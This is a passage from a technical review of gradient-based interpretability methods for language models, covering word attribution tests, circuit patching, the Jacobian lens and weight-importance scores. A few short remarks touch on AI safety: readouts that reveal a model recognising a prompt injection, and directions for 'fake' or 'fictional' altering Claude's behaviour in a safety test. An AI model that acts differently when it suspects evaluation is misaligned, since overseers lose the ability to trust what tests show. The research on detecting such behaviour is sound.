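attention share × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × masking effect)

The attention share traces how much information flows from the token to the final position through the attention layers, and the shares of all tokens sum to 1. The curvature term estimates the second derivatives of the target's log probability with respect to the token's embedding by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s. The masking effect is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked.

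Pramanik and colleagues argue that curvature can reveal influence where the gradient vanishes. This is true at a sharp minimum, but not on a plateau. At x = 2 in the saturation example, the first and second derivatives are both zero. In their own example of a saturated function, log(1 + eᶻ), the slope and curvature are both nearly zero (about 0.000045) at z = −10. Only the masking term would detect influence in these cases, because it measures the effect of a large change.

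*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, a method that needs less computation and applies gradient times input inside the network. It takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to an attention layer's output at the last position, then computes the dot product of that gradient with each token's attention-weighted contribution to that output. It sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest over several layers.

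Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, replaces the usual attention weights, which tend to concentrate on a few tokens, with a looser similarity measure that spreads the scores more widely. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 0.32 seconds per film review. Integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds, and Value Zeroing, which blanks out token representations and reruns the model, took 45.2 seconds.

### Scores that rise with the number of words kept

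Both methods were evaluated on two tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, zeroes the rest and measures how close the predictions stay to the original ones. Soft-NC removes tokens with those same probabilities and measures how far the predictions move. Both tests divide the result by the effect of zeroing the whole prompt.

Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well on these tests just by giving high scores to everything. They demonstrated this with Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews from IMDb:

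| Method | Tokens kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method, because they kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods did.

HETA's main results come from these uncorrected tests. On GPT-J 6B and a benchmark of long-range word associations, it scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, against 2.05 for the best of nine other methods. The lead was similar on models with up to 70 billion weights. But HETA's Soft-NS score on the same benchmark was 2.31, and Huang and Chan's formula for Soft-NS can't produce a number above 1.

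A second test has a similar problem. Pramanik and colleagues joined a passage from a story to a science fact that answers a question. They then subtracted the share of attribution on the story from the share on the relevant words of the fact. That difference can't exceed 1 either, yet they report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. The published definitions don't match the published numbers, so the size of HETA's lead is not good evidence. HETA also has a built-in advantage on any deletion test, since one of its terms measures what happens when each token is masked.

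Huang and Chan fix this by making every method keep the same number of words on average. They raise all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that the average score equals a set value. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 keep an average of two words out of four. Squaring them lowers that to 1.2 without changing the ranking. They repeat the test for average scores from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

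On the corrected tests, the differences between methods shrink. Across five datasets, no method clearly won on Soft-NS for either Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B. Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC on both models, beating the runner-up by 0.919 to 0.887 on one and 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. The larger lead depends on one dataset, the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, without which Value Zeroing and plain attention weights both do better than Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan also used the same corrected tests to choose the number of layers for each model and dataset, which favours their method.

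On the second model, random scores averaged 0.499 on Soft-NC, level with integrated gradients and ahead of saliency and gradient times input. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words badly or the model needed more context to do the task.

### Explanations from untrained networks

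Deletion tests check whether a score matches the model's behaviour, while an older test checks whether the score depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer or all at once, and compared the explanations before and after. If a method's output barely changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. The gradient of a linear function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do.

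*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed an earlier test of whether their scores change when the model's weights are randomized. Both methods alter the gradient as it passes back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) then found that the scores did change for all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified, which include saliency and integrated gradients. Passing this test doesn't show that a method's scores are meaningful, since a method that scrambled the weights into meaningless scores would also pass.

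*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the worry to the whole field, collecting cases in which attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity related to human emotions, because they had not corrected for making thousands of comparisons.

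Its own experiments use probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Much of the information was already in the words, and the random layers preserved it. Training did add information in the small model Pythia-160m, where probes for the latitude and longitude of place names did better on the trained final layers than on random ones.

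A sensible-looking highlight does not establish that the model has learned the concept, because the highlight might look much the same without any training. These experiments do not show that word attributions are false, since the gradient of a random network still correctly measures how that network's output responds to small changes in its input.

### Replies and remedies

Some defenders of saliency maps blame the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the random-weight check depends on the images. The paper used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for the model with random weights, so it passed the check.

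Others expect better methods to fix the failures one by one, or would judge explanations only by their usefulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that most of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies, even if they aren't called that. A test of usefulness can also return a false positive if nobody compares the result with one from a random network. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

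Its main remedy is a significance test. For word attributions, a researcher could measure how well the scores predict the real effects of changing each word, then repeat the measurement on B random networks. The p-value is

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks, which need no training, are enough to reach p = 0.048. The paper also recommends that researchers state exactly what they are explaining, repeat the analysis with different data and settings, and report the uncertainty.

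A significance test can't help when the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Suppose a review calls a film both "awful" and "terrible", and either word alone would make the model predict a negative rating. Deleting only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so a deletion test gives each word a score of zero, even though deleting both changes the prediction. Either word is enough, but a ranking of single words can't show that. Networks have the same redundancy inside, where other components can make up for a deleted one (self-repair).

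## Attributing an output to internal components

Word scores treat everything between the prompt and the output as a single function. Researchers swap activations between two runs of the model to find out which parts of the network, such as a particular attention head or feed-forward block, were responsible for the output.

### Swapping one activation

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is". The researcher runs the model on the Poland prompt, the counterfactual, and saves its activations. They then run the France prompt with one component's output replaced by its saved value, and measure how much this changes a chosen quantity, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Warsaw". The network really produces the swapped-in value, which is often not true of the zeros used in ordinary ablation.

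The gap between two logits works well as a metric when a question has one right answer and one obvious wrong one, but measuring other behaviours takes more care. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. The paper checks that its metric tracks this behaviour before looking for the components responsible for it.

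Each swap takes one forward pass. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one feed-forward block, so testing every component takes 156 passes. Testing the connections between components takes far more, because a large model has billions of them.

### Estimating every swap at once

Attribution patching replaces those runs with a first-order estimate:

estimated effect = (a − ã) · ∂z/∂a

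Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt, ã is its activation on the counterfactual, and z is the number to explain. The formula is gradient times input, with the counterfactual activation as the baseline instead of zero. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the original give the estimates for all components. Since a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, the total compute is roughly that of four forward passes, however many components there are.

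Suppose an attention head outputs (2, 1) on the French prompt and (0, 2) on the Polish one, and the gradient of z with respect to this output is (1.5, −0.5). The French output minus the Polish one is (2, −1), so the estimated drop in z from swapping in the Polish output is 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 3.5. If a real swap lowers z from 6 to 3, the true drop is 3. The estimate is 0.5 too high because the gradient changes between the two outputs.

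The same calculation works for connections between components (edges), since later components can read whatever an earlier one adds to the residual stream. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as the difference in the earlier component's output times the slope of z with respect to the later component's input.

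### From scores to circuits

A circuit is a set of components and edges that can do a task largely without the rest of the model. To build one, the researcher ranks the edges by score, keeps those above a threshold and replaces the values on all other edges with counterfactual ones. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing kept) / (full model − nothing kept)

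If z is 6 in the full model, 4 in the circuit and −4 when every edge carries counterfactual values, faithfulness is 8/10 = 0.8.

The threshold is arbitrary, so the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuits of many sizes. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) explains its two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits do the task, and higher is better. The circuit–model difference (CMD) measures how much their behaviour differs from the full model's, and lower is better.

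CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that make the right answer less likely, and so outperform the full model. A high CPR therefore shows that a method found components that help with the task, but a circuit that outperforms the model does not faithfully reproduce its behaviour.

### Two ways to miss an important component

Attention is a common source of bad estimates. In each head, softmax turns the attention scores into weights that sum to 1. If s is the list of weights and g is the slope of the output with respect to each weight, then

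slope for the score of position j = sⱼ × sum over k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.999 and another 0.001, and only the first holds useful information (g = 1 and g = 0). The slope for the first score is about 0.001, yet blocking that position would lower the output from 0.999 to 0. Because the attention is saturated, the slope gives almost no information about the effect of a large change. EAP-IG recovers much of what the single slope misses by averaging the gradient along a path from the counterfactual, as integrated gradients do.

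Now suppose two positions hold the same information. The weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and g is 1, 1 and 0. The slope for the first score is again about 0.01. This time, actually blocking the first position also has little effect, because most of its weight moves to the second and the output falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. Blocking both positions lowers the output to 0.

This is self-repair within a single attention head. The gradient approximates the effect of the swap fairly well, but that effect is itself misleading, so neither averaging the gradient nor actually running every swap helps. Edin and colleagues compare the problem to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either bullet would be fatal, so holding back one soldier at a time makes it look as if neither caused the death.

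They found attention self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The counts also depend on the cutoffs they chose for counting contributions as similar and weights as large. In a more direct check, blocking the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of blocking each alone.

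Earlier work also attributed self-repair to backup attention heads, which take over when another head fails, and to feed-forward neurons that normally erase part of what a component writes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced some of it to the normalisation layers, which rescale what remains after a component is removed.

### Three changes to the backward pass

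Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together. GIM alters backpropagation in three places and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

In the attention layers, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature before taking the slopes, which flattens the attention weights. A temperature of 2 turns 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 into about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third position, which holds different information, now counts for more, so the slopes cancel less completely. With the new weights, the formula gives 0.042 instead of 0.010. The true derivative also requires dividing by the temperature, which gives 0.021. This is still tiny next to the joint effect of 0.98, but building a circuit depends mainly on the ranking.

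In the normalisation layers, GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), and the layer scales their sum to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first component would give (0, 1), so the second component's contribution would grow from 0.8 to 1 and hide part of the effect of the removal. Holding the scaling factor constant keeps that contribution at 0.8.

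GIM's last change is to halve the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, such as the query and key in an attention score. In the paper's example, the input is 3, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5, so the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the score by 180, but gradient times input gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the input once through the query and once through the key. GIM also halves the gradient where attention weights multiply values and where the feed-forward block multiplies by a gate.

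Halving is exact only if the input affects both sides equally. A component that affects the query but not the key gets half the credit it should. The temperature change also assumes that a disturbance always reaches all the interacting scores, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive.

### GIM on the benchmark

The table lists CPR first for EAP-IG, the strongest earlier method with results on every task, and then for GIM. In the indirect-object task, the model has to finish a sentence with the right person's name. ARC is a set of school science questions.

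| Task | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1.85 → 2.24 | 1.63 → 2.02 | 3.20 → 3.54 | 2.08 → 2.54 |
| Arithmetic | – | – | – | 0.99 → 1.09 |
| Multiple choice | – | 1.16 → 2.47 | 1.64 → 2.52 | 1.05 → 1.65 |
| ARC, easy | – | – | 1.53 → 2.36 | 1.04 → 1.39 |
| ARC, hard | – | – | – | 0.98 → 1.65 |

GIM averages 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, 0.93 for plain attribution patching and 0.27 for random scores. Arithmetic has the smallest gain in the table, although Edin and colleagues single it out as a task with especially large gains.

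Actually swapping edges one at a time is practical only on the smaller models. On GPT-2, this scored 2.30, slightly better than GIM's 2.24. On Qwen2.5, it scored 1.21 on indirect objects and 0.85 on multiple choice, while GIM scored 2.02 and 2.47. A gradient method can therefore build better circuits than the exact measurement it was meant to approximate, because a circuit depends on how its parts work together.

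GIM also beat hybrid-ens, the winner of the benchmark's 2025 competition, on all three combinations where both have results, although their GPT-2 scores were nearly equal (2.24 and 2.23). Hybrid-ens combines several versions of attribution patching with a method that learns which edges to prune. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining methods in this way worked well, as did filtering out components whose effect was unstable.

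GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. CMD, as used in this comparison, ignores the sign of the scores, and Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage is in distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones.

The GIM paper tests the method's three changes separately on word attribution, which uses the same backward pass and takes less compute. The score is how far a prediction falls after the top-ranked words are deleted. On Gemma 2 2B, GIM averaged 0.56 over six datasets. Removing the halving lowered the score to 0.21, removing the frozen normalisation lowered it to 0.44, and removing the temperature change lowered it to 0.54. The temperature change, which corrects for the paper's main discovery, attention self-repair, therefore contributed least on this model. On Qwen2.5 3B, removing the frozen normalisation improved the score on five of the six datasets, though it mostly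 worsened results on a companion test.

### The Jacobian lens

Attribution patching explains one chosen number on one pair of prompts. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a gradient method for the more open question of which concepts a model holds at a given moment. The method differentiates the model's final residual stream instead of a loss, so it needs no target token.

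The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts with the residual vector h at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to this vector changes the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. The lens averages the Jacobian that describes this effect:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over source positions t, the same or later positions t′, and 1,000 ordinary prompts. On a single prompt, the Jacobian reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and what the model is doing with that concept at the time. Averaging keeps mainly the general tendency.

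To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this averaged table and then proceeds as in the logit lens, with W as the unembedding matrix:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

The extra step matters when the layers use different coordinates. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0), the later layers on average turn that into (0, 1), and the token's unembedding vector is (0, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, while the J-lens gives it 1.

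*J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. With the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens shows "Spiders" at layer 21, ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, and then shows "legs" and "claws".

Another related method, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer by matching the model's final predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to predict the final answer early, so it is poorly suited to finding the intermediate step in the spider prompt.

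### Exchanging a spider for an ant

A word in a readout may not affect the model's answer, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the readouts by changing the activations. Each token has its own direction at each layer. The researchers measured an activation's coordinates along two tokens' directions, swapped them and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" are 3 and 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3.

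Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the swap at every position, its top answer was "6". On 50 questions that also depend on an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also swapped the answers' directions, to check whether the "spider" direction just contained some of the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

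The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each representation into two parts, a combination of at most 25 J-lens directions and the remainder. The J-lens part held about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time across 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer 28% of the time, and 6% when they held the J-lens coordinates at their original values.

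The J-space is the paper's name for the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens directions. The model seems able to use the contents of this space for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded on only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for those numbers may not match their tokens.

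Another experiment used eight passages whose language the prompt never named. Replacing Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" made it name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently represents the language in more than one way, and the swap affects only some of the tasks that depend on it.

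### The workspace comparison

Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, from neuroscience. In that theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that many systems can read. The Spanish experiment fits this theory because the model needed the J-space to name an author but not for routine writing.

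The J-space is linked to speech partly by construction, because the lens measures effects on future words. The stronger evidence is that the same directions can also change unspoken reasoning. However, the paper acknowledges that a transformer has no clearly separate specialised processors and no loops within a forward pass, both central to the theory. Without those requirements, a sceptic can object that much of what remains, such as flexible use and control on request, comes naturally with the ability to report a concept. The paper also concedes that the plain logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably.

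Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, accept the analogy. In their view, being conscious of a piece of information just means that it has entered the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious. They look for two abilities. According to *J-Space*, they find strong evidence that Claude makes information globally available and preliminary signs that it monitors itself, but they point out that it lacks a body, lasting episodic memory and activity of its own between inputs. *J-Space* concludes only that a shared format may be useful to any system that has to keep intermediate results for later use. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

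### Nanda's review and the open replications

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work before publication. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) is enthusiastic. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it, though better access than the logit lens does. He declines to give a strong opinion on whether this amounts to a global workspace, which he calls the paper's least interesting claim.

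Nanda and two colleagues built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Results on several languages and on typing errors replicated well. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Telling the model what to think about had a moderate effect on the readouts. The layers formed less tidy bands than in Claude. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the experimenters made a mistake or because the model was weaker.

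Results on the questions with an intermediate step were harder to interpret. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suggests that the model may represent "Paris" as roughly "France" plus a "capital city" direction, so that exchanging "France" would change the answer without any two-step reasoning. The timing results count against this explanation for Claude. For Qwen, he suspects that the questions the model could answer were too easy to show whether it was using two-step reasoning.

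Reproducing the lens takes little compute. Each prompt needs one backward pass for every entry in the residual vector, which Jacobian Scopes avoided by picking a single direction, but the table has to be computed only once per model and layer. Nanda reports that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000. His team needed about an hour on eight graphics processors to build a rough lens from four prompts for a model with 397 billion weights. *JLence*, a reproduction written from scratch, runs on a single Mac with models of up to 9 billion weights.

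For safety work, Nanda values the lens for suggesting hypotheses about strange behaviour. He was impressed that readouts showed the model had recognised suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. He was less convinced by experiments in which removing the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space changed how Claude behaved in a safety test. This may just have stopped the model from writing those words, which would alter everything it wrote afterwards. He expects many false positives and would want other evidence before believing a readout.

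The lens also cannot show concepts that no single token names. Qwen's vocabulary helps here because one Chinese token can stand for a whole phrase. Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the readouts for puns, poems and crossword clues. Pushing activations away from those tokens' directions made the model treat a pun about boiled eggs as ordinary nutrition advice. The team hand-picked that example, though, and describes the finding as preliminary.

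### Cleaner averages and single neurons

Later work improved the lens by changing how it averages. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that a few pairs of positions account for most of the influence between positions, and that a lens built from only the top 10–20% of positions works significantly better. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, blame the lens's errors on very noisy gradients at some positions. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and learns weights for combining them, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also modifies the backward pass, as GIM does, and filters out spurious tokens. In their preliminary tests, it surfaced intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens. Even with these fixes, the lens is tied to single tokens, and in the last layers it shows little beyond the upcoming output, a limitation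 that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes.

Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) used the J-lens to read these vectors. Researchers have usually described neurons by the inputs that activate them, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

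One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of them had missed the shared output. In at most about 1% of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning through most of the network.

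Earlier circuit tracing gave some support to using neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues used gradient attribution to find about 100 feed-forward neurons that control whether a verb agrees with its subject (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They also found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, the trained dictionaries that researchers often use in place of neurons. Facts are more spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved added concepts related to that fact.

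## Scoring the importance of individual weights

Researchers who want to delete, protect or edit part of a model often need to know which weights matter. Removing billions of weights one at a time is impractical, so they estimate each weight's effect on the loss with the first-order approximation, which multiplies the slope by the change in the weight. The resulting score depends on the change chosen for each weight, and different choices can reverse the ranking.

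### Two weights, two rankings

Suppose a model has a large weight of 2.0 with a gradient of 0.05, and a small weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.5.

Increasing the large weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.0005, while increasing the small weight by the same amount raises it by about 0.005. Ranking by gradient size assumes that every weight moves by the same amount, so it puts the small weight first.

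Setting a weight to zero changes it by its full value. The predicted change in loss is then −2.0 × 0.05 = −0.10 for the large weight and −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 for the small one. Ranking by weight times gradient therefore puts the large weight first. The same ranking applies if both weights change by the same percentage.

Each ranking is correct for only one kind of change. The two probably disagree often in real models, because large gradients tend to occur on small weights. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) found this pattern during fine-tuning in every part of the network it examined except a newly added final layer.

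### A switch on every connection

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) derives the weight-times-gradient score by multiplying each weight by an imaginary switch, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. When a switch is on, the slope of the loss with respect to it equals the weight times the weight's gradient.

SNIP uses the absolute value of this product because Lee and colleagues wanted to prune networks before training, when a connection with a strong effect in either direction is worth keeping because training can still adjust it. In a trained model, the sign indicates whether removing the weight would help or hurt. Both products in the example are positive, so the approximation predicts that removing either weight would improve the model's predictions on this text.

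SNIP made networks much smaller with little loss of accuracy, but this is weak evidence that it chose the right individual weights. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) randomly shuffled which weights SNIP kept within each layer, and accuracy fell only when very few weights remained. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling barely changed the overall distribution of the remaining weights. SNIP seems to have helped mainly by choosing how many weights to keep in each layer. When weights were pruned by size after training, shuffling reduced accuracy after far fewer weights had been removed, so the choice of individual weights matters more in a trained network.

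Removing many weights at once adds another source of error. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) shows that, to first order, the effect is the sum of the weights' individual scores, but this sum leaves out interactions between the weights. If an output is the product of two weights, the sum counts it twice, as gradient times input did with queries and keys.

The accuracy of a first-order prediction also depends on the size of the change. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) moved the weights of one layer of Qwen3-4B along the gradient of a chosen token's logit. First-order predictions were accurate for steps of length up to 0.01 but not at 0.1. Setting a weight of 2.0 to zero is a step of length 2.0, which is far longer, although in a different direction.

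### Squaring before averaging

A weight's slopes on different texts can cancel when averaged. If the slope is 0.5 on one text and −0.5 on another, the average is 0, even though changing the weight affects the loss on both. Squaring the slopes before averaging avoids this and gives 0.25 here.

The diagonal Fisher information averages squared slopes in this way. For each text, it also averages over every answer the model could give, weighted by the model's own probabilities. In the three-token example from the start, the probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weight that connects the first hidden entry, 1, to the second token's logit has a slope of −0.8 if the target is the second token and 0.2 otherwise. The weighted average of these slopes is 0, as it is for every weight, but the weighted average of their squares is 0.16.

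*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares the shortcuts that many implementations take. The "empirical" Fisher uses only the correct answer, which would give 0.64 here instead of 0.16. Some popular software sums the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, so positive and negative gradients can again cancel.

Van de Ven tested these versions with elastic weight consolidation, a method that trains a network on a new task while penalising changes to weights with high Fisher scores on old ones. After a small image classifier learned five tasks in sequence, its accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical version, 83.4% with the batched one and 69.5% with no protection. Even crude scores gave most of the benefit. The exact version needs a separate gradient for every possible answer, which is impractical for a language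 model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Sampling one answer from the model's own probabilities avoids this, and the classifier reached 83.8% with that method.

Multiplying the Fisher score by half the squared weight gives an estimate of how far removing the weight would shift the model's predictions. Hessian-based methods use the curvature of the loss in a similar way. The table shows each score for the two example weights, calculated as if their gradients were the only data.

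| Score | Change it describes | Large weight (2.0) | Small weight (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | Same small amount for every weight | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Weight times gradient | Removal, or the same percentage for every weight | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Squared gradient | Same small amount, without cancellation between texts | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Half the squared weight times the squared gradient | Removal, without cancellation between texts | 0.005 | 0.00125 |

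### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, applied the removal score to large language models:

WAG = −weight × gradient

The WAG score is SNIP's product with its sign reversed and without the absolute value. A positive score predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss. Datta and colleagues also prove that WAG measures how sensitive the loss is to small percentage changes in the weights, and that the most damaging combination of such changes of a given total size is proportional to the WAG scores with their signs reversed.

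They set the top-ranked weights to zero in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, then tested the models on coding, school mathematics and common sense. Llama's accuracy fell almost to zero on most of the tests after it lost about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone did not reliably cause a collapse. In one example, Qwen was asked to divide $20 among Greg and his three siblings. After losing 8,000 weights, or two per million, it just repeated "Greg".

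These results are good evidence that WAG finds fragile weights, but they contradict its formula, which predicts that removing the weights with the most negative scores will lower the loss. Removing those weights wrecked the models too. The proofs cover only small percentage changes, whereas removing a weight changes it by 100%, and these experiments removed thousands at once.

Datta and colleagues also used WAG for four practical tasks, with more modest results:

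- **Allocating experts:** WAG determined how many small added subnetworks, called experts, each layer should get. Llama's average accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 60.8% for the best alternative, but the standard error was 2 points.
- **Compression:** WAG chose which groups of weights to store at high precision. On Llama, this gave a coding score of 35.2%, well above the 29.2% for random groups but close to the 34.8% for an older curvature-based score. On Gemma, all these methods were within a point of each other.
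- **Unlearning:** To make a model forget chosen facts, they updated only the 75% of layers that WAG ranked highest. This worked better than updating every layer and ran 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast. Without a comparison against 75% of layers chosen at random, it is unclear how much of the gain came from WAG.
- **Editing facts:** WAG chose which layer to edit, and improved the overall score by an average of 3.4% over the standard way of choosing.

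### Weights needed for everything

A model that can only repeat "Greg" will fail at every task, including mathematics, so the collapse doesn't show that the missing weights had anything to do with mathematics in particular.

"Super weights" are the extreme case. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes on every passage. Zeroing a few super weights listed in an earlier paper multiplied the model's perplexity by 3,663. If a researcher scored weights on refusals, such weights could easily top the list, but removing them would stop the model from writing sentences as well as from refusing properly.

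Size alone does not reliably identify important weights. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect. Even when removing a weight does damage a model, that weight is not necessarily a good one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only OLMo-1B's largest weights, its accuracy on science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64%.

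The usual remedy is to score the weights on a second task too. Suppose one weight scores 0.9 on refusals and 0.9 on ordinary text, while another scores 0.2 and 0.01. The second weight's scores are better evidence of a link to refusal, even though its refusal score is lower. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, and keeps only the weights that rank highly for mathematics and not for an unrelated task. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) separates shared weights from language-specific ones by multiplying each weight's size by the gradients it accumulates during fine-tuning on Chinese, English or French.

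Such comparisons often show that little of the model is specific to one task. When *TLoRA* (2026) subtracted importance scores for coding from those for mathematics, most parts of the model showed almost no difference. The main exceptions were two kinds of attention matrix in the middle layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found "universal" attention heads that affect several tasks and had to exclude them before looking for specialised ones.

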